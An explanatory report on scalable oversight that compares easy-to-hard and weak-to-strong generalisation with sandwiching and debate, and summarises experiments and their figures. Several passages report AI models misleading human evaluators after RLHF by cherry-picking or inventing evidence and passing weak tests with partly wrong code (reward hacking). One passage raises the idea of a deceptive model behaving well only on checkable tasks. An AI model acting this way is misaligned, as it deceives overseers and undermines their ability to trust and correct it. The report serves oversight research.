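# Easy-to-hard generalisation, weak-to-strong generalisation and debate, compared with iterated amplification

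## The problem of supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot fully judge unaided. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, gain most of their knowledge by learning to predict text. Developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks, which requires a person or an automated system to mark which answers are good. This works while the markers know the subject better than the model does, but becomes unreliable when the model writes a proof or a program that they cannot assess.

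The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed a little. Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of training AI with a limited amount of human oversight (recounted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as the supervision of systems that may be better than people at most of what a task requires. The focus thus moved from how much people have time to check to what they are able to check. These two limits are easy to confuse, partly because experimenters often restrict people's time to simulate a lack of ability.

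### Where a training signal comes from

The simplest training signal is a demonstration. A person writes a good answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce that answer and others like it. This requires a supervisor who can do the task.

Preference ratings are easier for people to provide. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically compare two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model on these choices to predict how a person would rate any output. The original model then produces many outputs, the second model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the original model towards outputs that score well. Developers use the second model because the procedure requires far more ratings than people could supply.

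Developers do not need a human rater when a program can check whether an answer is right. The program runs generated code against unit tests (small checks that a given input yields the expected output), or compares a numerical answer with a stored one, and assigns a reward based on the result. These rewards are usually called verifiable rewards. Human judgement is still needed once, at the start, to write the tests.

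Here, the generator is the model that produces answers. An evaluator is a model trained to score answers, and it is called a reward model when its scores are used in training. The supervisor is the person or weaker model whose judgements provide the training signal. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the supervised model and its supervisor.

### What training does with a supervisor's mistakes

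When a supervisor approves a wrong answer, training makes similar answers more likely. These mistakes partly cancel out if they are scattered, but not if they are systematic. For example, if people tend to approve confident answers with plausible evidence attached, training rewards confidence and plausible evidence whether or not the answer is right, and the generator learns to supply them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared what human evaluators approved with what was correct. They used an ordinary training procedure, training two small language models first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, and asked people to judge each model's outputs from before and after the reinforcement learning. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and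 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. People working without a time limit had already fixed the reference answers and tests used to check the evaluators' judgments.

After reinforcement learning, evaluators' approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also made more mistakes. On the reading task, with a reward model built from human evaluations of that task, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. On programming it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Among reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before and 65.1% after. Although nobody had instructed them to mislead, the trained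 models cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests while being partly wrong.

The programming half of the experiment also bears on verifiable rewards. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they imitated human judgement by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The check was automatic, but the generator still learned to pass it without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it remains a practical nuisance. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, uses automatically scored tasks, but its staff still screen runs for reward hacks and have several people review the suspicious ones, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

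The models in the 2024 experiment had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is very small by current standards. The evaluators had the knowledge they needed but too little time. Applying the result to a supervisor who has enough time but lacks the expertise is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable, since the mechanism requires only that the supervisor's errors follow a pattern.

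### Producing an answer and checking one

A task can be hard to do even when its result is easy to check, and supervision depends mostly on checking. Formal mathematical proofs are the extreme case. Anthropic announced in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that its model Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, working largely on its own over 11 days. The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. A supervisor who could never have written the proof can still rely on it, provided that the formal statement it proves matches the theorem.

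Most work has no such checker. A researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as Ansh sorts tasks into those that people can do themselves, those whose results they can evaluate but could not produce, and those that they can neither perform nor accurately evaluate. Ansh doubts that these categories are ordered by difficulty. Designing secure cryptography may be just as hard as research on making advanced AI safe, and people may be better at judging cryptography only because more labour has gone into it. If so, a model could be trained in a field with good checks to prepare it for an equally hard field without them. Whether what it learns in one field would transfer to the other is an empirical question, and Ansh offers an intuition but no data.

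Demonstrations can train a model only on tasks that people can do. Preference ratings also work for tasks that people can't do but can evaluate. Neither method, on its own, provides a useful training signal for tasks that people can neither do nor evaluate.

### Two families of response

One response is to strengthen the supervisor until it can again match the model, usually by having copies of the model help it. Proponents hope that checking work is generally easier than producing it, and that the help will improve along with the model. In debate, models argue against each other before a weaker judge, whose verdict supplies the training signal. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions by giving subquestions to copies of the model. Developers then train the model to imitate the resulting answers and repeat the process with the improved model.

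The alternative is to accept limited supervision and try to make the model generalise well from it. A large model may already have the relevant knowledge from earlier training, so supervision may only need to draw it out. Easy-to-hard generalisation supervises the model only on tasks that people can check and relies on what it learns carrying over to harder ones. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on unreliable labels from a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model will outperform that supervisor.

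In partitioned expertise supervision, proposed in 2025 as partitioned human supervision, each specialist judges whether one candidate answer in their own field is right, so most specialists can only rule an answer out. The method doesn't fit neatly into either family.

Like many researchers, Ansh uses "scalable oversight" to mean only the first family, but in this report it means the whole problem. Ansh also thinks researchers should mix the two families freely, since both are attempts to train models well when the available labels are hard to trust.

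### Testing the methods while experts can still check

Methods for supervising models beyond human ability are hard to test, because if no one can judge the model's answers, no one can tell whether the method worked. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without any help from experts, including written materials. Experts assess the results only at the end. In Cotra's example, a group with no clinicians and no access to the medical literature tries to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. If a method kept succeeding on the first attempt, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models, there would be some reason to trust it without experts to check the results.

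Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first small version in 2022. They used the simplest method they could think of, which was to let people chat with the model, an assistant with 52 billion parameters. People worked on two tasks, both made up of multiple-choice questions with four options. One used MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for a story that would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Five people worked on each task and answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it.

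| Condition | MMLU, % correct | QuALITY, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, confidence-weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 written-out chains of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

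People using the model scored much higher than the model did alone or than they did unaided. They did this by questioning it in several ways. They asked for individual facts and definitions before asking for help with the whole question, cleared the conversation and tried again, or presented each option as a separate true-or-false question. For questions about the stories, they asked for quotations that they could look up. They learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

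These results should be discounted somewhat. On MMLU, the gap between the participants and the model was small, since four unaided people voting together did as well as the model at its best. Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant from each task for scoring too high unaided (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), which kept to the design's assumption but also removed the people whom the model was least likely to help. They showed participants the correct answer after every question, which would not be possible in real oversight, although scores rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. They also left the model unchanged, whereas Cotra's design would have had participants retrain it.

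With the model's help, average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. But on questions where the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answers were right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. A supervisor this overconfident would regularly pass errors into training while feeling sure they were correct.

Adding a person does not reliably help either. *READY or Not*, a 2026 paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. It also identifies interaction design and the reviewer's expertise as factors. Bowman and colleagues had noted earlier work in which fixed explanations from an AI system led people to trust it too much. Their own participants could question the model and catch it in contradictions, which may explain some of the difference.

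Sandwiching is also limited by its use of tasks with known answers. Ansh points out that a model trying to deceive its supervisors could probably recognise such tasks, behave well on them, and misbehave elsewhere.

### Why the problem is now practical

In 2022 researchers had to create a capability gap artificially, using time limits and unfamiliar exam questions. Models now take on work that a supervisor would need days to repeat. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Performance is uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's November figures, in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

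Models' abilities are uneven because reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement, and that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

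AI laboratories are using their current models to build the next ones. Bodkin and colleagues cite the companies' own reports that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the output. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too advanced for experts to understand. They found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

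## Easy-to-hard generalisation: supervising only the tasks people can check

Easy-to-hard generalisation suits fields like mathematics, which has thousands of exercises with known solutions alongside problems that nobody has solved.

A generator's skill at producing answers or an evaluator's skill at judging them could carry over from easy problems to hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) rely on the evaluator's skill in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. If a model that has learned to judge answers to easy problems can also tell good answers from bad ones on hard problems, it can train the generator on problems people can't check.

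### Training the evaluator

Sun and colleagues used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and gave the models these problems with worked solutions and answers. For levels 4 and 5 they supplied only the questions. MATH includes answers to the hard problems too, so the researchers could score the results afterwards, as in sandwiching. They used the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open mathematics model.

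The researchers first trained a generator to imitate solutions to the easy problems (supervised fine-tuning). They then trained an evaluator on correct and incorrect solutions to easy problems. Finally, the generator wrote many solutions to each problem, including the hard ones, and the evaluator scored them.

Evaluators of this kind come in two main types. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution reaches the right answer. Its training labels are easy to produce because a program can check each final answer. A process reward model predicts whether each step is correct. People can label the steps by hand, as in the PRM800K dataset. The labels can also be estimated automatically, by having a model complete the solution many times from a given step and measuring how often it reaches the right answer. Sun and colleagues also trained an evaluator on both outcome and step labels. This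 evaluator outperformed both other types when people had labelled the steps, but adding outcome labels did not help much when the step labels were automatic.

A process reward model scores each step, and these scores have to be combined into one for the whole solution. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, multiplying them gives the solution about 0.24, so one doubtful step greatly lowers the solution's score.

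The simplest use of the scores is to choose among sampled answers. Suppose the generator writes six solutions to a problem:

| Final answer | Evaluator's scores | Votes | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 0.8, 0.6 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

A majority vote picks 12. Best-of-n, which takes the single highest-scoring solution, picks 7. Weighted voting, which adds up the scores behind each answer, picks 15. Because weighted voting needs several well-scored solutions to agree, one bad solution that the evaluator scores too highly has less effect on the result. Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting worked better than best-of-n.

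Weighted voting also beat majority voting, and by more on levels 4 and 5 than on the easier levels. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34B model reached 52.5% on MATH500, a standard test set of 500 problems from all five levels. Majority voting over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0% with a generator of the same size that had also seen only easy solutions. Sun and colleagues concluded that evaluators generalise from easy to hard better than generators do. This inference is a little loose, because majority voting is wrong more often on hard problems, which leaves more for any useful evaluator to correct. The researchers also judged their evaluators mainly by the gain from re-ranking rather than by how accurately they assessed steps.

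### What reinforcement learning added

Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator as a reward model. They tried several algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses scores for new answers generated during training, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The reward could include a check of the final answer on easy problems, but came from the evaluator alone on hard ones. The table gives the 7B model's results on MATH500, with one answer per problem. MetaMath is a second set of demonstrations, written by ChatGPT, which the researchers paired with automatic step labels.

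| Training | Levels 1–3, % | Levels 4–5, % | All, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PRM800K, easy demonstrations only** | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| then PPO on easy problems, final-answer check | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| then PPO on all problems, with evaluator | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| **MetaMath, easy demonstrations only** | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| then PPO on easy problems, final-answer check | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
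| then DPO on easy problems, with evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| then PPO on all problems, with evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| **MetaMath, demonstrations from all levels** | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| **Best earlier reinforcement learning, all levels** | not given | not given | 33.0 |

In the main result, a model with human supervision only on easy problems scored 34.0%, five problems out of 500 more than the 33.0% scored by the best earlier model trained on all difficulty levels.

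The breakdown by difficulty weakens the headline result further. The percentages imply that about 262 of the 500 problems were hard. Reinforcement learning on MetaMath raised the number of hard problems solved from about 39 to 42, and the number of easy ones from about 105 to 128. On PRM800K the gains were about 7 hard problems and 41 easy ones. A score near 15% on 262 problems has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the MetaMath gain on hard problems could easily be chance. Reinforcement learning mostly made the model better at the kinds of problem for which it already had answers.

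It is also unclear whether the evaluator's scores on hard problems helped. On MetaMath, DPO on easy problems alone exactly matched PPO on all problems. When Sun and colleagues included the hard problems in DPO training, accuracy on levels 4 and 5 fell to 10.7%.

An appendix describes runs that also received the true final answers to the hard problems, and these did worse than runs with easy answers only. With PPO and no evaluator, adding the hard problems and their answers lowered accuracy on levels 4 and 5 from 15.3% to 13.4% on MetaMath, and from 14.1% to 10.7% on PRM800K. Correct labels should not be worse than none, so the most likely explanation is that the model was too weak to learn from hard problems. If so, easy supervision beat full supervision here partly because full supervision was of little use to this model.

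The coding test is somewhat better evidence for the evaluator. Sun and colleagues took 500 problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, and trained the evaluator, an outcome reward model, only on the introductory tier. The 34B generator, also trained only on that tier, wrote 16 programs per problem, and the evaluator picked one.

| APPS tier | One program, % solved | Evaluator's pick of 16, % solved | At least one of 16 correct, % |
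|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory (100 problems) | 21.0 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| Interview (300) | 6.0 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| Competition (100) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |

On the interview tier, the evaluator raised the number of solved problems from 18 to 32, even though these problems were harder than any it had trained on. The competition result is based on only three problems. The last column shows how often the evaluator picked a correct program when one was available, which was about two thirds of the time on the introductory tier and a little over half the time on the interview tier. With the 7B models, the rate was about half on every tier, so it is unclear whether the evaluator's judgement got worse as the problems got harder.

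### Training on easy examples without an evaluator

A separate evaluator may not be necessary. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models easy questions with correct answers and tested them directly on hard ones. The questions covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general knowledge that requires combining several facts, and arithmetic word problems. The main model was Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters. In some experiments, they only placed eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. In others, they adjusted the model's parameters or trained a small classifier on its internal states, generally using 160 examples.

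Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on hard questions after training on easy examples, hard examples or none. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, the SGR is 8/10, or 80%. The measure resembles the performance gap recovered (PGR) in work on weak-to-strong generalisation, but its baseline is the strong model's score with no examples rather than the weak supervisor's score.

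The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. On the college questions, it stayed near 100% for Llama-2 models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. If hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending a fixed budget on easy labels more often than not gave better results on hard questions. Training on easy labels also gave better results when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

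Hase and colleagues think that a few easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and that this works in much the same way however hard the question is. This would explain why ten examples are enough, but it also means that this kind of training can't draw out an ability the model doesn't have. Because the SGR is a ratio, it can be high even when hard examples help very little. A model that went from 20% to 21% after hard examples and to 20.8% after easy ones would also have an SGR of 80%.

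The effect weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, solved examples from eighth-grade tests recovered 74% of the gap, while examples from third-grade tests, written for eight-year-olds, still recovered 57%. However, the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in earlier training.

Sun and colleagues' results also support this. Their 34B generator scored 24.8% on MATH500 after imitating easy PRM800K solutions and 25.6% after imitating solutions from all levels. The gap was wider with the better MetaMath solutions, where the generator scored 32.2% after imitating easy solutions and 35.4% after imitating all levels. An evaluator therefore has to improve on a baseline that already generalises fairly well.

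### Whose difficulty?

These results depend on what counts as hard. Hase and colleagues used six human measures of hardness, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, and a seventh based on how well smaller models predicted the answers. Models did worse on questions that were harder by each measure, but the measures correlated only weakly with one another.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, removed human opinion altogether. They collected the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In the version they used, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

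P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

where θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. A model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability.

The resulting rankings matched the human ones poorly. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length in MATH. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on grade-school word problems but at −0.08 on MATH. Different tasks are hard for models and for people. A language model can make mistakes when counting, which is trivial for a person, but may easily answer a question most people can't if it depends on an obscure fact in the model's training data.

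Kordi and colleagues then split each dataset into ten bins by difficulty, fine-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time, and tested them on the others. Gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance, sometimes until the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, training on the easiest bin helped with nearby bins, but the benefit quickly faded in the harder half. Kordi's group argues that Hase's and Sun's groups may have overestimated transfer, because a "hard" set chosen by human measures still contains many questions that models find easy.

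The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Kordi and colleagues report the change from the model's original score, while the SGR compares easy training with hard training. If neither kind of training helps much, their measure shows a failure to generalise, while the SGR may show that easy data are nearly as good as hard data. Kordi's group also started from models already trained to follow instructions, so there was probably less untapped ability to draw out than in the base version of Llama-2. They trained only generators, so they did not test Sun and colleagues' claim about evaluators.

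People can label only the tasks that are easy enough for them, and the model must generalise further when the remaining tasks are much harder for it than the labelled ones. The best case for the method is therefore a task that people cannot check but that is easy for models. Human ratings of difficulty alone will not identify such tasks.

Researchers can also control difficulty by generating problems with a program. *RLVE* (2025) describes programs that do this, for instance by lengthening a list that the model has to sort. This method sets difficulty precisely, but it covers only one way a task can become harder. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on simple instances of a task improved results on more complex ones with every method except plain fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning did best. Transfer was almost zero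 or even negative when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, so longer problems of a familiar kind are a relatively easy test of generalisation.

### When easy problems stop teaching

Reinforcement learning needs problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem. For a model that succeeds with probability p and writes G answers, this happens with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight answers, all the scores match under 1% of the time at p = 0.5, but 66% of the time at p = 0.95 and 92% at p = 0.01.

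This explains two results that seem to contradict each other. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained models on either the tenth of a problem set they failed most often or the tenth they failed least often. On grade-school word problems, a 14B model gained 39 percentage points from training on the hardest tenth and 8 from the easiest. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, found that a 1.5B model trained on MATH levels 1 to 3 did better than one trained on all five levels, even on level 5 problems, where it scored 14.9% compared with 12.5%.

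"Hard" means different things in these two experiments. Pikus and colleagues' hardest problems were grade-school exercises that their models could still sometimes solve. Yadav and colleagues' small models almost never solved the hardest competition problems, so those problems contributed mostly noise. Yadav and colleagues expect the pattern to reverse for large models. This account fits a weaker model in Pikus and colleagues' study, which still got many of the "easy" problems wrong and gained 37 points from the easiest tenth and 40 from the hardest. Pikus and colleagues also report better transfer to a much harder exam, but that exam has only 15 questions, so the improvement from 33.3% to 40.0% is one more correct answer.

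It can be hard to tell whether a model is learning a problem slowly or cannot learn it at all. Earlier work had identified problems that models occasionally solve yet seem unable to learn. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) shows that retesting the same model changes the classification of many of these problems, and that models do improve on them, at about a third of the usual rate. Some problems that a model never solves become learnable when rewritten in easier forms. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026), which uses this approach, reports that up to 18.9% of hard problems became solvable during training, against 1–4% for earlier methods. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) moved from easy to hard tasks on a schedule and found that the easy ones helped at first but had to be phased out to prevent overfitting.

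This creates a difficulty for a method that allows supervision only on easy tasks. As a model improves, it always succeeds on more of the tasks that people can check, and those tasks no longer produce a training signal. A curriculum does not help if the harder stages have no labels. The method then needs an evaluator that can score hard tasks, which makes it depend more heavily on its central assumption.

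### Does checking generalise further than producing?

Sun and colleagues start from the idea that evaluation is easier than generation. This is plausible for problems with one short answer, but it isn't always true. An appendix to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many acceptable answers, a generator needs to find only one, while an evaluator must correctly classify any answer it receives. For example, it is easy to draw two networks that differ in structure by giving them different numbers of links, but it can be much harder to tell whether two given networks have the same structure.

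Even where checking is easier, the skill may not transfer. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked evaluators to find the first wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions from four mathematics datasets, or to report that there was none. The scores below combine accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions, so an evaluator that approves everything scores zero.

| | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
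|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward model, automatic labels (Math-Shepherd, 7B) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Process reward model, human labels (PRM800K, 7B) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| General reasoning model (o1-mini) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| Right answers reached through a faulty step, % | 3.5 | 18.8 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

The second row is close to a direct test of easy-to-hard evaluation, because PRM800K contains only MATH problems. The score falls by about 18 points between MATH and Omni-MATH, so the evaluator's judgement carries over to harder problems but gets substantially worse. Careful human labels on easy problems seem to transfer better than automatic ones, although the two evaluators being compared also started from different base models. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) gives some evidence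 against this. It reports that a 1.5B evaluator trained only on MATH, with automatically built labels, outscored a rival of the same size on both olympiad sets, though the rival had scored only about 19 on each.

Stronger generators also make errors harder for the evaluator to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) distinguishes recognising correct answers from catching wrong ones. Correct answers were harder to recognise on harder problems, but catching errors had no consistent relation to difficulty. It depended mostly on the generator, because more capable models make mistakes that are harder to spot. This affects training too, because an evaluator needs wrong answers to learn from. If the best generator no longer fails on easy tasks, developers have to get those answers from a weaker one, and the evaluator then trains on errors that are easier to spot than the ones it will face.

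*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators on 200 solutions by three leading models of 2025 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which asked for open-ended work such as proofs. Mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps. A 72B process reward model that had scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify, while GPT-5 scored 69.7. Weaker evaluators failed by approving nearly every step. Evaluators that were better at solving such problems tended to rank higher, which is a bad sign for a supervisor who hopes to use an evaluator much weaker than the generator.

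Pandit and colleagues report a hopeful result. When the three models graded their own solutions, they usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, which the researchers take as evidence that checking is easier than solving. However, the comparison is biased towards checking. An evaluator that approves every step agrees with the human graders exactly as often as the steps are right, so it matches the solve rate without checking anything. Someone guessing at random would also judge about half the steps correctly, but couldn't write half the steps of a proof that way.

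### When hard tasks need a different standard

The last row of the ProcessBench table shows a problem other than lost accuracy. On grade-school problems, a right answer almost always comes from sound reasoning, so an evaluator can learn to treat a right answer as a sign of sound reasoning. On Omni-MATH, about half of the right answers came from solutions with a faulty step. The models that wrote those solutions are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But rewarding right answers is nearly the same as rewarding good reasoning on easy problems, so an evaluator trained on them has no reason to prefer one to the other.

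Checking a school exercise means verifying each calculation, but checking a proof also means verifying that the argument covers every case and that the theorems it cites apply. An evaluator is unlikely to learn these extra checks from examples that never require them. In one of Pandit and colleagues' cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. A fairly strong open evaluator accepted the step, but the human graders rejected it. In Zheng and colleagues' study, even human annotators with doctoral-level training hesitated over solutions when they did not know the right approach, so the researchers gave them reference answers. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement.

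Outside mathematics and code, the standard for a good answer may be entirely different. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check with training on open-ended requests. Training on open-ended requests with a reward model improved performance in mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on checkable problems transferred poorly to open-ended tasks. Gains on those tasks required a reward model, and they soon levelled off when a program did the checking. The experiments covered single replies without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to long research tasks. They are still evidence against Ansh's idea of using fields with good checks to prepare a model for fields without them. The reward model that open-ended tasks require learns from preferences, which reintroduces the errors that Wen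 and colleagues measured.

The evidence for the method is strongest where a hard task is a longer or more intricate version of an easy one and both are judged by the same standard. Much of mathematics and programming fits this description, at least while a correct final answer is good evidence of sound reasoning. Judging whether a research plan is worthwhile, or whether an AI system is safe to deploy, fits it less well. Like sandwiching, experiments on exam questions also do not account for models that recognise when they are being checked.

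## Weak-to-strong generalisation: training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Unlike easy-to-hard generalisation, weak-to-strong generalisation does not require people to label any tasks correctly. A weak supervisor labels tasks of every difficulty, getting many wrong, and developers train the strong model on these labels anyway. The strong model may do the tasks better than its supervisor, or it may copy the supervisor's mistakes.

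### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They split each dataset in half and trained the small model on the true labels of one half. They then used this model, the weak supervisor, to label the other half, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the same large model on true labels to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision, a score called the ceiling.

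The experiment resembles sandwiching, except that a small model replaces the non-expert and the true labels replace the expert. It needs no human participants, so researchers can repeat it quickly with any pair of models and any task that has known answers. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

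They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

Like the supervision gap recovered, PGR doesn't show how large the gap was, and when the gap is small, PGR is very sensitive to changes in the student's score. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%, a fall in the student's score from 61.5% to 60.5% lowers PGR from 0.75 to 0.25.

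### Results on language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but by how much depended heavily on the task.

For the language tasks, the researchers converted 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment into yes-or-no questions. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

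In chess, the models had to find the best move in a puzzle. PGR exceeded 0.4 when the supervisor was only slightly weaker than the student, but was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Larger students also recovered a smaller share of the gap. The models had seen chess games in pretraining, and some students trained by much weaker supervisors played worse than the same model without any further training. Burns and colleagues got better results with bootstrapping, which uses a series of models of intermediate size, each labelling puzzles for the next one up. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

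Reward modelling was the task closest to real use. The models predicted which of two chatbot replies people had preferred, using data from the training of ChatGPT. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the supervisor was not much weaker than the student. It rose by 0.1 to 0.2 when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the replies, without the preferences. RLHF relies on this kind of model, and Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman systems.

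### The confidence loss

On the language tasks, the best results came from a change that lets the student disagree with its supervisor. Training normally minimises the cross-entropy (CE), which is low when the student gives a high probability to the label. Burns and colleagues added a second term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1)

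This is equivalent to training on a mixture of the two answers. Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3 that a statement is true, while the student gives 0.8, which rounds to 1. With α = 0.75, the student trains towards 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The student therefore learns to treat the statement as true, even though the supervisor rated it as probably false.

The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the student learns from the supervisor before it starts to rely on its own answers. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Burns and colleagues suspected that a large model has trouble imitating a smaller model's errors, and the extra term made the student copy even fewer of them.

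The method did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students and lowered performance on some datasets. It also used some knowledge of the right answers, because the researchers set the cut-off for rounding so that half of the examples in each batch counted as true, matching how they had balanced the data. Setting the cut-off this way is only practical when there are few possible answers.

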